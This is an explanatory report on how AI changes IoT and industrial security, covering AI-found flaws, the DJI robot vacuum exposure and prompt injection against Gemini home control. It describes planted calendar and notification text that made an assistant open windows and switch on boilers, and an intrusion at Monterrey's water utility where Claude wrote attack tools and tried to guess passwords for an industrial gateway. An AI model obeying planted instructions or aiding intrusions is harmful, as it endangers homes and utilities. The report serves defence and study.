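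Apparently no one reported this flaw for 18 years, and then two companies found it at about the same time. This suggests that when models become able to find a flaw, several groups may find it within months of each other, and not all of them will report it. The usual practice of keeping a flaw secret while the maker writes a fix works best when nobody else is likely to find it. Anthropic expects the fix could take months to reach the machines in use, even though servers, unlike home routers, usually have professional administrators.

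Commercially available, general-purpose AI models can sometimes find software flaws. *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, describes a researcher who used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to find an unreported flaw in a widely used media program. The model needed some human guidance to prove the flaw was real, because the test computers had too little memory and the problem did not appear at first. The researcher later ran the same procedure without any Anthropic model. If other models do well enough, one company blocking misuse of its own models can delay attackers but not stop them.

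In all of this work, people were most useful for checking. The Forescout researchers reviewed the rules at the start and the results at the end, and the APNIC researcher had to work out why a real flaw could not be observed. An attacker can skip some of this checking because, if a botnet operator tries a faulty attack on a stranger's camera, the worst likely outcome is that the camera restarts. A false report to a manufacturer, however, can waste a day of its engineers' time.

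### Does variety still protect devices?

A flaw in a shared stack affects many products, but an attack written for one model often fails on another because the processor, memory layout or rest of the firmware differs. Adapting an attack to each model used to take skilled labour, which gave uncommon models some protection.

Forescout tested this protection too. Kovacs (2026), in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*, reports that its researchers used Claude to adapt a working attack from one PLC made by the German company WAGO to another. The attack used a known flaw in Nucleus, one of the stacks from Project Memoria. Claude succeeded, but the work took hours, cost hundreds of dollars and left the controller permanently unusable. Cybersecurity Dive adds that the researchers still saw significant hurdles to repeating the attack without human guidance.

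By the earlier calculation, if adapting an attack costs $500 and a hijacked device earns $1, an attacker needs more than 500 reachable units to profit. Many unpopular camera models would have that many. However, the $500 excludes the researchers' time and the ruined controller, and an attacker who needs a test unit of every model has to buy one of each. The variety of devices still protects a model that sold only dozens of units, at least from criminals who are after money.

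It does much less against saboteurs, for whom a single water utility may be worth far more than $500. They also might not mind if the attack destroys the controller, since the attackers at the Polish wind farms aimed to disable equipment.

Variety in software gave routers little protection even before AI, because makers reuse so much code. It mainly protected products with unusual software, including much industrial equipment, and AI removes that protection.

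### New flaws when old ones are enough

Botnet operators have seldom needed new flaws, as Mirai and its successors showed. Researchers can also break into old devices without much difficulty. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting zero days in abandoned hardware* (2025) describes how the security company took full control of a Netgear router and a Bitdefender security box, both discontinued, from the local network for a hacking contest in February 2025. AI models were much weaker then. In Forescout's tests that year, 55% failed basic tasks in finding flaws, according to ITPro's *Brace yourselves for a vulnerability explosion, Forescout warns*.

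A new flaw is of little use to an attacker who can already get into a device. New flaws matter more for devices whose owners have changed the password, installed the updates and closed the remote login. They also matter to botnet operators who compete for the same devices. For example, the exploit Daniel Kaye added to Mirai reached routers that Mirai had not reached by trying passwords.

When researchers publish a new flaw, it becomes an N-day on every device that doesn't get the fix, and it stays one permanently on devices past their end of life. AI searches by well-meaning researchers therefore add to the supply of old flaws that attackers already rely on. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the number of flaws published each month doubled in 2026, and that half of those found by AI let an attacker run code on the target remotely. That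 share is probably high partly because people point their AI tools at the most dangerous kinds of flaw.

Many flaws in embedded software have yet to be found, including in small industrial products. In 2026 Forescout announced 22 new flaws in serial-to-IP converters, small boxes that connect older equipment to a modern network. It also found tens of thousands of converters from major makers on the open internet, though it cautions that these do not necessarily have any of the new flaws. Some owners had made attacks easier by publishing the names of their models and even photographs of the installations.

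### Who gains

Anthropic expects that AI will help defenders more than attackers in the long run. The best argument is that a maker can search its code before selling the product and needs to fix each flaw only once, which leaves later attackers less to find. The maker also has the source code, which made the search about six times cheaper and twice as fast in Forescout's study. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) asks whether the current surge in discoveries will make future software safer. It probably will for new products from careful makers. For example, new servers can now ship without the EDK II flaw, which had existed for 18 years.

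The security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan put more weight on systems that nobody can patch quickly. In *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities*, written for the network equipment maker Cisco, Lee (2026) likewise expects AI to keep finding flaws that are difficult or effectively impossible to patch. He recommends protecting devices with such flaws from the network around them.

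These views mostly concern different products, so they conflict less than they seem to. A browser maker that learns of a flaw can protect most of its users within days. A flaw found in a router past its end of life gives attackers a way in, and gives the owner a reason to unplug the router if they ever hear about the flaw. For many rarely patched devices, better tools for finding flaws help only attackers, because no one else can act on what the tools find.

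The optimistic case also depends on makers having people to handle the reports. Forescout's 80 hours of validation come to about 15 minutes for each of the 312 candidates. Siemens could spare an engineer for two weeks, but a company that sells one model of camera may have nobody who understands its networking code, and most of the unchecked AI findings that strangers send it could be false. Forescout concludes from its own tests of AI models that finding flaws is now easier than deciding which ones matter, patching them and limiting the risk from the rest.

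Forescout's chief executive, Barry Mainz, says that owners should prioritize containing risk over patching. Forescout has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells products for containing risk, but the patching record from Project Memoria supports him, at least for equipment already in use.

How long attackers keep this advantage depends on how fast people replace old devices, which AI does little to change. Suppose, unrealistically, that every router sold from 2027 onwards were free of flaws. If routers last ten years and owners replace them at a steady rate, half of those in use today would still be running at the end of 2031, with all the flaws AI had found in them by then.

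## The DJI robot vacuums: an owner, a coding agent and 7,000 strangers' homes

Some flaws in connected devices are fixed while the devices are still in use. In February 2026 the Chinese company DJI, best known for its drones, fixed a flaw that had exposed thousands of its robot vacuums. The flaw was in DJI's own servers, so the owners didn't have to do anything. Sammy Azdoufal, the customer who made it public, had wanted to drive his vacuum with a PlayStation controller, not to look for security flaws. He used an AI coding agent to help.

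### From a game controller to 24 countries

Azdoufal is a 32-year-old French programmer in Barcelona who heads AI work at a holiday rental company. He bought his DJI Romo in December 2025 and started using it in January. DJI's app can move the vacuum, but DJI has not documented how. According to Android Authority, Azdoufal therefore had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, analyse the app and help work out how it communicated with the vacuums. His own program then logged in to DJI's servers as the owner of one vacuum.

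*French programmer says he accidentally hacked 7000 robot vacuums* (Forster, 2026) gives Azdoufal's account of what happened next. After connecting the controller, he decided to make the vacuum sound as if it were crying when its battery ran low. While looking for the battery reading, he began to see data from thousands of other people's vacuums. He emailed DJI, got no immediate reply and contacted The Verge, a technology news site.

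Sean Hollister of The Verge watched a live demonstration on Tuesday 10 February and published his report on the 14th. Digitpatrox reposted it as *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*. Because Azdoufal had used an AI model, Hollister wondered at first whether the vacuums were an AI hallucination. He gave Azdoufal the serial number of a Romo that a colleague had just reviewed in another country. Azdoufal could see that the vacuum was cleaning the living room and had 80% of its battery left. Within minutes he also had a floor plan with the correct size and shape of each room.

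There is less evidence about the cameras and microphones. Azdoufal says he and a friend tested watching and listening through a vacuum. By the day of the demonstration, DJI had blocked outsiders from the cameras, microphones and steering, so the only video Hollister saw came from Azdoufal's own vacuum, and it opened without the security PIN. DJI later admitted that the fault could have let strangers watch live video. It called this "theoretical", but also said actual cases were "extremely rare" and nearly all involved researchers testing their own devices, with "a handful of potential exceptions". DJI therefore could not rule out that somebody had watched a stranger's home.

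News reports give three totals, which count different things. Azdoufal's laptop listed 6,700 devices in 24 countries in the first nine minutes of the demonstration. The Verge rounded the number of vacuums to "roughly 7,000". TechSpot's headline figure of more than 10,000 also includes DJI's portable power stations, which are large batteries that connect to the same servers. About 7,000 is the best figure for homes with a camera and a floor plan at risk, though it probably leaves out vacuums that were offline at the time.

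### The missing permission check

When a customer logs in, a server has to check who the customer is and what that customer may see. DJI's servers correctly accepted Azdoufal as a customer but did not check which vacuums were his, so they gave his program data from every customer's vacuum.

DJI stressed that it had always encrypted data sent between the vacuums and its servers. Encryption protects data from someone who intercepts the connection, but Azdoufal had a valid login and received the data in readable form. The drone trade site DroneXL (2026) called DJI's statement true but irrelevant. DJI also said that it stored data from European vacuums on servers in the United States. Azdoufal, who was in Barcelona, could see devices in several regions, and the security researcher Kevin Finisterre told The Verge that keeping data on an American server does not stop DJI's employees in China from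 accessing it.

As another precaution, DJI stored room maps on the vacuum itself, which DroneXL had described as "privacy by design" when the Romo went on sale in Europe. During the demonstration, a vacuum belonging to Hollister's colleague still sent out its floor plan.

DJI's servers would have had this fault even if AI had never existed. Any customer who could write a program that the servers accepted would have had the same access as Azdoufal.

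### What the agent contributed

Very few customers could write such a program. DJI's app shows owners their own vacuums, so an owner who uses only the app has no reason to suspect that the servers would show them anyone else's. To find the fault, someone had to contact the servers without the app, which meant learning the undocumented protocol that the app, servers and vacuums use to exchange messages.

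Developers often rely on "security by obscurity", assuming that outsiders will find it hard to work out how a device's firmware functions, according to *Large-Scale Security Analysis of Real-World Backend Deployments Speaking IoT-Focused Protocols* (Tagliaro, Komsic and colleagues, 2024). An obscure protocol doesn't keep out a determined expert, but a curious owner may give up after an evening of tedious work, much of which an agent can do.

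In *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, Lichtenberg (2026) uses the case to argue that AI coding tools make it much easier for people with less technical knowledge to find and exploit flaws. That may be true, but Azdoufal is a poor example. Forster reports that he is a programmer who used to work in cybersecurity. Nobody has published how many hours he spent with Claude Code, or tested how long the same work would take by hand. He gave the demonstration less than six weeks after he first used the vacuum, and a skilled programmer could plausibly have done the work in that time without AI.

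Other people found the fault at around the same time. DJI says in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that its staff discovered it in late January during a routine review, and that two independent researchers then reported it through its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Azdoufal doubts that DJI found it first. Even if he is right and was one of the two researchers, at least one other person found it. DJI does not say whether its staff or the researchers used AI. If they didn't, the fault would soon have been found without Claude Code.

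Agents probably make more difference to how many people try. To use invented figures, if one owner in 10,000 has the skill and patience to work out an undocumented protocol by hand, the chance that at least one of 7,000 owners will do it is about 50%. If agents raise the share to one in 1,000, about seven owners will do it, and the chance that nobody does falls below 0.1%. A product with a million owners would have had about 100 such people even before agents. Obscure protocols therefore gave the most protection to products with few owners, which make up most of the long tail.

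They gave less protection against criminals, who could buy one vacuum and pay a programmer to study it if enough units were in use to make it worth the cost.

### Similar faults that people found without agents

People had found faults like DJI's for years, and some were worse, though Lichtenberg also calls the security gap that automated systems are creating "unprecedented." In 2023 the researcher Sam Sabetan discovered that Nexx, which made internet-connected garage door openers, plugs and alarms, protected all its customers' devices with a single password. According to a CISA advisory, anyone who examined Nexx's app or firmware could find the password and use it to control any customer's garage door or plug. SecurityWeek reported that an intruder could also have taken over the alarms. Sabetan estimated that the fault affected more than 40,000 devices, nearly six times the number of vacuums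 in the DJI case.

Academic researchers had described this kind of fault even earlier. *Discovering and Understanding the Security Hazards in the Interactions between IoT Devices* (2018) found that most of the cloud services it examined did not strictly check whether commands from a device were authorised. It recommended that both the server and the device keep a record of which account owns the device, and check requests against that record. Samsung's SmartThings service already required the owner's credentials each time a device logged in, so DJI could have copied a working example. *Burglars’ IoT Paradise* demonstrated attacks through cloud messaging services on products from iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum, and from the smart-home company Tuya. Tuya acknowledged the findings and paid the researchers a reward.

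Tagliaro and colleagues measured a related problem on a much larger scale, using Shodan to find more than 337,000 servers that exchange messages with connected devices. About 32,000 of them (9.44%) exposed information. By analysing phone apps, they separately found two servers that exposed sensitive data. One belonged to a wearable heart and lung monitor. Anyone could read its users' names, ages, breathing rates and precise locations without logging in, and an attacker could have altered the readings. The other revealed the location of cars and whether their anti-theft alarms were on.

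These servers had a simpler fault than DJI's, because they gave data to people who had not logged in. An internet-wide scan would miss a fault like DJI's, which appears only after someone logs in as a customer. Finding such faults across the industry would require an account, and often a device, from every maker. Nobody knows how many of these faults exist. Owners who use agents to customise their own devices are well placed to find them by accident.

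DJI had had security problems before. In 2017, Finisterre found that its developers had left the keys to its cloud storage in publicly available code. According to DroneXL, he could see customers' flight logs, passport scans and driving licences, and DJI offered him a $30,000 reward but later threatened him with legal action. A year later, the security company Check Point reported another flaw that put users' privacy at risk, according to Vanian (2018). In 2024, hackers took over vacuums made by another company, Ecovacs, and used them to chase pets and shout racist abuse through the speakers.

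### One repair for every vacuum

DJI released its first fix on 8 February, but some of its servers did not get it. Two days later, a spokesperson told The Verge that DJI had resolved the problem the previous week. About half an hour later, Hollister watched thousands of vacuums appear on Azdoufal's map. DJI completed a second update the same day, and by the next morning Azdoufal's program could no longer reach any vacuum, including his own.

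Even with this mistake, DJI took at most about three weeks to fix the fault, counting from the date it says it found it. ASUS's router updates took six months, and Sky's took 17.

One missing check in DJI's cloud service exposed vacuums in 24 countries. DJI controlled all the servers that needed the check, so it could act quickly, without finding the owners or waiting for them to install anything. Old cameras with factory passwords and no maintained cloud service can't be fixed this way, because somebody has to change each one separately.

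However, a cloud service doesn't guarantee a repair. Nexx had central servers too, but the company did not respond to Sabetan. Popular Science's *These WiFi garage doors have a major cyber vulnerability* said owners could only unplug their devices and contact the company. Nexx had also built the shared password into the devices, where customers could not change it. Changing it only on the servers would probably have cut off every device that still used the old one.

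The makers Tagliaro and colleagues contacted also responded differently. The heart monitor's developers answered a second email and began moving to a new server, but kept the old one running for people who had not yet updated the app. The maker of the car device never replied, despite several reminders. When a company closes, nobody is left to repair its service.

The maker therefore largely determines whether the public benefits when more people can get past obscure protocols. One curious customer can get a fault fixed for everyone if the company maintains its servers, but otherwise intruders can use the same discovery to get in, and nobody will fix the fault.

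Azdoufal posted about his discoveries online as he made them, which gave DJI little time to respond. He told The Verge that following the usual rules would probably have left the fault open for much longer. DJI had already begun its repair but finished only after The Verge pointed out that vacuums were still exposed, which gives his argument some support. The argument would be much weaker for a router flaw, since routers can stay exposed for months after a flaw is published, even when the maker cooperates.

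The February updates did not fix everything Azdoufal had found. He could still watch his own vacuum's video without the PIN, and The Verge withheld the details of another flaw because it was so serious. DroneXL reported on 17 February that at least one flaw remained and that DJI had promised a fix within weeks.

DJI has since had the testing company TÜV SÜD examine the app and a newer vacuum, the Romo P2. DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control* says that the test found only low-risk problems and that DJI has fixed them. The company's summary doesn't mention a test of the servers, where the February fault was. The original Romo had received several security certificates in 2025, before the fault came to light.

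Owners of the Romo 2 range, which includes the P2, can avoid depending on DJI's servers. TechRadar's *DJI's second-gen Romo robot vacuum looks like the lovechild* describes a Local Data Mode that cuts the vacuum's internet connection entirely. Wilmot (2026) reports in *DJI adds new privacy setting to its robot vacuums* that the vacuum can still navigate and avoid obstacles. DJI had not extended the mode to other models by the end of October, so owners of the original Romo, whose homes the fault exposed, still relied on the servers. Romo 2 owners who switch the mode on cannot control the vacuum from outside the home, and probably do not receive automatic updates while it is offline.

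## Assistants that operate devices, and instructions planted by strangers

Azdoufal used an AI agent to help write the program that drove his vacuum. With Google's Gemini for Home or Amazon's Alexa+, nobody has to write a program, because a language model interprets each request and chooses the command. Akella (2025) announced in *Gemini for Home* that Gemini would replace the older Google Assistant on speakers and displays and work with devices already connected to Google's system. A language model could therefore control a lamp bought years earlier with no change to the lamp's firmware.

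By August 2026 Google was offering early access to Gemini for Home in 20 countries, according to its *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*. Switching moves everyone in the home to the new assistant at once, and the household can't go back to the old one.

### From a sentence to a switch

Older assistants mostly matched speech to fixed commands, but a language model can handle much vaguer requests. One of Google's examples is "The sun is too bright in the living room", which should make Gemini close the blinds. The model has to work out which device the person means and what that device should do. It then picks a tool, such as the function that moves the blinds, and fills in the details. The tool passes the command to a hub or to the maker's server, which sends it to the device.

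Home Assistant can run on the owner's computer and offer its functions to a language model over MCP. OpenClaw is open-source agent software that people also run themselves, and it can use Home Assistant as one tool among many. Zhan and colleagues used this combination in their test home. A command to a light took 117 milliseconds there on average. The agent's message took about 36 of those to reach the MQTT broker, and Home Assistant used the rest to check the light, switch it and check it again.

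Those times don't include how long the model takes to interpret a request, which is probably much longer. Google (2026) reported in April that it had changed how it processes commands to lights and plugs, making them up to 1.5 seconds faster. That saving is more than ten times the whole delay in the test home.

An agent can sometimes control a device without an official connection. Zhan and colleagues later added a phone whose agent operates manufacturers' apps through the screen, as a person would. This agent can control products it has no other way to access, which probably include much of the long tail.

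### Which actions need a PIN

Google's *Secondary User Verification* rules for device makers require a PIN for unlocking, disarming an alarm, opening a door, garage, gate or window, and switching a camera on or off. The rules also cover restarting a router or updating its software, but they don't require a PIN for turning on an oven. The maker's service checks the PIN, so a model that misinterprets a request can't approve the action by itself.

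Ovens are not on the compulsory list. The only required check for heating or cooling is a yes-or-no confirmation for air conditioners in Japan. Makers may add a check to any product, so some ovens could still have one. The Gemini phone app can turn on heaters, set thermostats and start coffee makers. Google warns that these controls are "for convenience only" and that people shouldn't rely on Gemini where someone could be hurt if a device failed to start or stop.

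The phone app is stricter about locks. It can't complete any security action that needs a PIN, and sends the owner to the separate Google Home app instead. The smart-lock maker Nuki tells customers that Google Home no longer supports locking or unlocking by voice because of the switch to Gemini and the PIN requirement. Nuki's customers therefore lost the ability to lock doors by voice, which is seldom dangerous, as well as the riskier ability to unlock them.

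The rules don't seem to cover every home. In a Home Assistant forum thread, *"Alexa, Open Overhead Garage Door" w/o PIN*, a user complains that Alexa requires a PIN for a garage door that Google Home opens without one. This is one person's report, but it has a plausible explanation. Google enforces its PIN rule when it certifies a manufacturer's connection, and a connection that an owner sets up at home may never go through certification.

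Amazon's Alexa similarly asks for a spoken PIN before unlocking a door and disables the feature after three wrong attempts, according to the lock maker Schlage (2023). Owners of Alarm.com security systems must opt in before Alexa can unlock a door, open a garage or disarm the alarm, and then need a four-digit PIN, according to *Alarm.com Skill Enable secure commands*. Schlage's instructions are older than Alexa+, so the new assistant may behave differently.

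Other systems leave more to the owner. Homey's *Enable PIN Protected Devices for Google Assistant* tells owners of its hub to choose which devices require a PIN when controlled by voice. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home has even more freedom, because no company certifies the setup. Zhan and colleagues note that OpenClaw's own security guidance names prompt injection as a major risk, but an owner can ignore that guidance.

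### An invitation that opened the windows

Prompt injection works because a language model receives both the user's request and the material it reads for the task as text, and it can't reliably tell instructions from information. The injection is "indirect" if the planted text arrives in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page, rather than from the user.

Willison (2024), in *Control your smart home devices with the Gemini mobile app on Android*, concluded that Google had considered this risk "at least a bit" when it first let the Gemini app control homes, because the app refused some actions on gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors. Google's examples did not include windows.

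Less than four months later, researchers told Google that they could open a user's windows with a calendar invitation. Their paper, *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025), describes 14 attacks on Gemini's web and phone apps and on Google Assistant. They planted instructions in emails, invitations and shared documents, using only their own accounts and devices. After the user asked about upcoming events, the assistant read the planted text along with the real appointments. In different tests, it then opened the apartment's windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights.

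Google had tried to keep these functions apart. In Gemini, a central model plans each task and hands parts of it to specialised agents for the calendar, email or home devices. The calendar agent could not start the home agent, but the central model read whatever the calendar agent returned and could start either agent.

The attacker needed the victim's email address and a way to get the invitation into the calendar. Owners can set Google Calendar to add invitations only from people they know, though the researchers expect most to keep the default. The stricter setting wouldn't stop a colleague or a former friend.

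The researchers adapted a risk standard from the car industry that combines the harm an attack could do with how easy it is to carry out. They rated opening the windows as critical, mainly for privacy, because someone could photograph the resident through them. They rated the chance of a burglary one step lower, as "severe". The boiler and the lights were rated high. The researchers put 73% of the threats at high or above, although the paper's list gives ten of 14, or 71%.

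All three home attacks narrowly counted as "very likely", with an average score of 2.5 across six marks against a threshold of 2.4. If one mark had been a point lower, the windows would have dropped to "very high" and the boiler and lights would have stayed at "high", so the ratings don't depend much on the exact marks. "Very likely" here means that an attacker needs little skill or equipment, not that such attacks are common. The paper describes no attack on a real household and gives no success rates.

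Google learned of the attacks on 22 February 2025. By late June it had added confirmations for risky actions, including some that control devices, better checks on links, and a classifier to detect planted instructions. In its statement, Google calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks in an apartment.

Nassi and colleagues calculated that a full set of defences would reduce the risk to medium for the windows and to low for the boiler and lights. They assumed that an attacker would then need expertise in AI, a cluster of powerful processors and several months of preparation.

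### The second test

That assumption soon looked too optimistic. On 17 August 2025, less than two months after Google's statement, SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, reported that it could control the same kinds of home devices again. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes how the company planted instructions in messages that appeared as notifications on the victim's phone. The researcher got past Google's new defences by trial and error, apparently without needing a cluster of processors. However, Google's changes differed from the full set that Nassi and colleagues had proposed, so this was not a proper test of the forecast.

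Google's defences now checked whether the user appeared to have agreed to an action. SafeBreach found a way to make an ordinary reply count as agreement to something the user didn't know about. A spoken "yes" therefore protects a window only if the person understands the question. An owner is less likely to give a PIN by accident, particularly if they have to enter it in another app that shows what is about to happen.

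On 14 November, 89 days after SafeBreach's report, Google confirmed that it had blocked the new attacks. As DJI did with its vacuums, Google made the fix on its side, so owners didn't have to update their devices.

More attacks of this kind are likely. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that this is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. Google's staff and outside researchers look for new attacks, and Google generates variations on them to retrain its filters. Gavish reports that fewer attacks now succeed but gives no figures. Google also uses fixed rules, such as limits on which tools may run one after another, which it can change faster than it can retrain a model. An attacker may find a gap in such a rule but can't use persuasive text to get an exception to it.

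### Where the agents run

Zhan and colleagues deliberately left prompt injection out of their study. They wanted to know how much a home's security depends on where its agents run and how they exchange messages.

Over ten minutes, the test system handled 280 operations, including sensor readings, MQTT messages and commands to lights. None of that traffic left the home's private network. For comparison, ten calls to a commercial model sent about 65 kilobytes to outside servers, though the researchers acknowledge that the two workloads were not equivalent. The test home's agents also sent requests to commercial models over the internet, so local messaging kept the commands inside the home but not all of the agents' information about the household.

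The logs were reliable as long as every program worked as intended. They recorded the sender, time and action for all 100 commands checked. To stop forged messages like those described earlier, each agent could sign its messages, and the broker could limit who may publish on each topic. Engineers have used both methods for years in other systems, but the study didn't test them.

The connection was another weak point. When the researchers switched off the phone's Wi-Fi, its agent was out of contact for almost 36 seconds. MQTT can reconnect in about nine milliseconds, so nearly all the delay came from the network. The phone fell back on a developer's cable connection, and an ordinary switch to mobile data would probably be faster. During any such gap, the owner cannot stop the agent or see what it has just done.

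Zhan and colleagues conclude that the way people deploy agents determines security "more than any model-level or prompt-level mitigation", but they tested one home and measured no such mitigations. Their evidence supports only the weaker claim that deployment matters as well as the model. The windows in Nassi's study are another example. Better training might have helped the model ignore the invitation, but Google had also chosen to let the same central model read strangers' invitations and operate the home.

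### Does an assistant expose an unpatched device?

Nassi's team showed that connecting a boiler to an assistant that also reads strangers' messages makes the boiler reachable from outside the home.

However, an attacker using this route can send only the commands that the hub offers, such as on, off or a temperature. To exploit a flaw in firmware, an attacker usually has to send a device something its designers didn't expect, and a hub normally has no command for that. The attacks on the windows and the boiler relied on a flaw in the assistant, which Google maintains, rather than in the devices, so updating the devices' firmware would not have prevented them.

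A self-hosted agent can be more dangerous if its owner also lets it browse the web and run programs on a home computer. Planted text could then lead it to contact anything on the local network, including a television box that accepts commands without a password. Old firmware would matter a great deal because the agent could reach devices from inside the network, as Kimwolf did through rented connections. Neither Nassi's team nor Zhan's tested this.

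A hub can also make an old device safer. Suppose an owner has opened a hole in the router's firewall to watch an old camera from work. Anyone on the internet can then try to guess the camera's password or exploit its known flaws. If the owner connects the camera to a well-maintained hub and closes the hole, strangers have to get past the hub first. The camera still has its flaws, but far fewer people can send it anything. It is also more realistic to expect one company to keep its hub updated than to expect updates from the makers of 20 cheap gadgets.

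The owner still has to close the camera's security hole, because adding an assistant leaves the old route of attack open. The camera may also stay connected to the maker's cloud service.

Hubs also concentrate the risk. Google said in 2025 that its interfaces gave outside developers access to more than 750 million home devices. The Kimwolf botnet had about 2 million. Not every developer has access to every home, but a missing permission check like DJI's could expose more devices through Google than any botnet has captured. Google is much better equipped to prevent and fix such a mistake than the maker of a $40 television box, so most owners probably still benefit from using a hub.

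Attackers can do more harm if the assistant has access to things it doesn't need. When an owner connects Google Home to the Gemini app, the app can control every device in that account, including any that the owner adds later or that someone else shares. Someone who connected it to dim the lamps may not remember this when an installer adds a boiler months later. Nassi and colleagues advise people to review these permissions and switch off those they don't use.

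Strangers can now trigger devices in some homes without sending any text. Since May 2026, owners have been able to describe an event for Gemini to look for in a camera's picture and have that event start other devices. Google's suggestions include a delivery, a red BMW in the driveway and a raccoon near the bins. A passer-by or an animal can therefore set off whatever the owner has linked to the camera. This hardly matters for a garden light, but it makes the feature a poor way to control a gate.

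An old camera on the open internet is usually safer behind a hub, but a heater that previously had only a wall switch becomes more exposed when connected to one. The added exposure is small if the assistant takes requests only from people in the room, and larger if it also reads their email.

### When nobody is attacking

Assistants also make mistakes when no stranger has planted instructions. Google's release notes for spring 2026 mention confusion between AM and PM when setting alarms, other commands interfering with household routines, and Gemini wrongly claiming that it couldn't control the lights. In August, TechRadar's *‘I just hope this all gets fixed soon’* reported complaints about "missing and broken features". Google was still trying to repair the assistant at the end of October, when *Gemini acting funny?* (Diaz, 2026) described a large update for a system that had been "a little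 wonky lately".

These reports don't show how often an assistant operates the wrong device. To use invented figures, suppose it gets one command in 1,000 wrong. A household that gives 20 commands a day would have about seven wrong actions a year, most involving a lamp or a speaker. A million such households would have 20,000 wrong actions a day. If only one in 10,000 of those were dangerous, there would be two dangerous actions every day.

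Mistakes may also become harder to notice. Gemini can now lower the blinds, dim the lights, set a timer and start a podcast from a single sentence. Someone who asks for all of that may not check whether the assistant has also changed the thermostat.

Using several agents in one home creates additional problems. In the test home, the agents sent each other full copies of their task instructions, and the copies stopped matching within minutes. One agent took part in an experiment over MQTT, but its chat session with its operator had no record of the experiment. Zhan and colleagues dealt with this by giving the agents a shared record that keeps every earlier version and flags conflicts.

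More confirmations would catch some errors, but people who have to confirm every temperature change will soon say yes without listening. Nassi and colleagues also suggest telling users what the assistant has done and offering a button to undo it. This would work well for an opened window if the owner reads the message and closes the window before a burglar notices it.

It could work for heating too. Some electronic switches act in under five milliseconds, too fast for another program to intervene, but a room takes far longer to overheat, so there is time to switch the heater off. In case the owner is asleep or the network is down, the heater needs its own temperature limit that neither the assistant nor the hub can change.

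## AI agents and industrial systems: the Monterrey intrusion and the simulated plant

In January 2026, an intruder used Claude to explore the office network of the water and drainage utility serving Monterrey, a large city in northern Mexico. Claude came across a gateway to the utility's industrial systems, which the intruder had not asked it to look for. It judged the gateway a valuable target and tried to log in, but failed.

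In simulated plants and laboratories, where they face fewer obstacles, AI models have since gone much further.

### What happened at Monterrey

In late February 2026, Gambit Security recovered a large collection of files from a series of break-ins that had begun in December at Mexican government organisations. Gambit asked Dragos to examine the files about the water utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 items from the intrusion, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

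The size of the wider campaign is uncertain. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts 11 government organisations besides the utility, while Help Net Security reports nine government bodies, including the utility. Nobody has identified the attacker, though SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* mentions the consistent use of Spanish as one clue.

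The intruder had Claude plan the intrusion and write the tools, and had OpenAI's GPT models sort the stolen data and write reports on it in Spanish. Claude's main program was 17,000 lines long, and Claude kept revising it as the intruder found out what worked. Claude also turned a basic system for controlling hijacked computers into a professional one within two days. Dragos estimates that the AI models cut days or weeks of programming to hours, although the methods were already public. Claude's tools were probably more reliable than TuxBot's, because Claude got results from a live network after every change.

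The intruder told Claude to gather information across the office network. On one server Claude found vNode, software that passes data between industrial equipment and office computers and lets staff monitor and control the equipment from a web page. Claude recognised what vNode was for within hours of the break-in, and rated it a priority because of its link to critical infrastructure. A single password protected the page. Claude read the maker's documentation, drew up lists of likely passwords and tried them in two automated rounds. None worked, and the intruder went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no sign that the intruder had entered the control network or seen any of the plant's operations.

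Dragos stresses that Claude identified the gateway without any prompting about industrial systems. The intruder had asked for a broad survey, and a good survey would include such a server, so the discovery doesn't mean Claude was pursuing an aim of its own. It is less clear who decided to attack the gateway. SecurityWeek reports that Claude recommended the attack, while Help Net Security reports that the intruder instructed Claude to carry it out. Both may be right if the intruder accepted Claude's recommendation.

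### More visible, but no new capability

Dragos concluded that AI had made OT more visible to attackers who were already inside an office network, but had given them no new industrial capability. It considers the added visibility serious because far more attackers understand office networks than industrial ones. An ordinary data thief might once have passed over the vNode server without knowing what it was. In its notice *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), WaterISAC, the group through which American water utilities share security warnings, likewise expects more potential attackers and less time to stop them.

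Dragos writes that mapping a network by hand takes considerably longer than with AI, but gives no measured time for comparison. Any intruder who looked up vNode online would soon have learned what it does, but one working by hand might not have bothered. If a network has 500 servers and each takes five minutes to look up (both figures are invented), the job takes about 42 hours. A thief who wants personal records has little reason to spend that long on it, whereas an AI model can check every server as part of the survey.

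The gateway had become visible, but a password that Claude couldn't guess was enough to protect the utility. The outcome might have been different at the American waterworks that had left factory passwords on their Unitronics controllers, because Claude's password lists included factory passwords.

Dragos, which sells network monitoring, argues that passwords, firewalls and updates will become less effective as models improve, and that utilities also need to monitor their control networks for intruders. The Monterrey intrusion is weak evidence for this argument, since an ordinary preventive measure worked there, but a utility that relies on one password has no other defense if somebody guesses it.

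### The water-plant exercise of summer 2025

Months before the Monterrey intrusion, researchers used an older Claude model to attack a simulated water treatment plant. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes the exercise, which Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, ran in summer 2025. PNNL wanted to speed up adversary emulation, in which defenders re-create an attack to see whether their protections would stop or detect it. They can then change the protections and repeat the attack.

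PNNL's researchers built a scaffold, software that turned their written requests into actions on the network and gave Claude Sonnet 4 some ready-made tools. Claude used these against a detailed water plant simulation that PNNL operates for CISA. In one run, a tool for bypassing a Windows security feature failed, and Claude switched to another known method that the researchers had not supplied.

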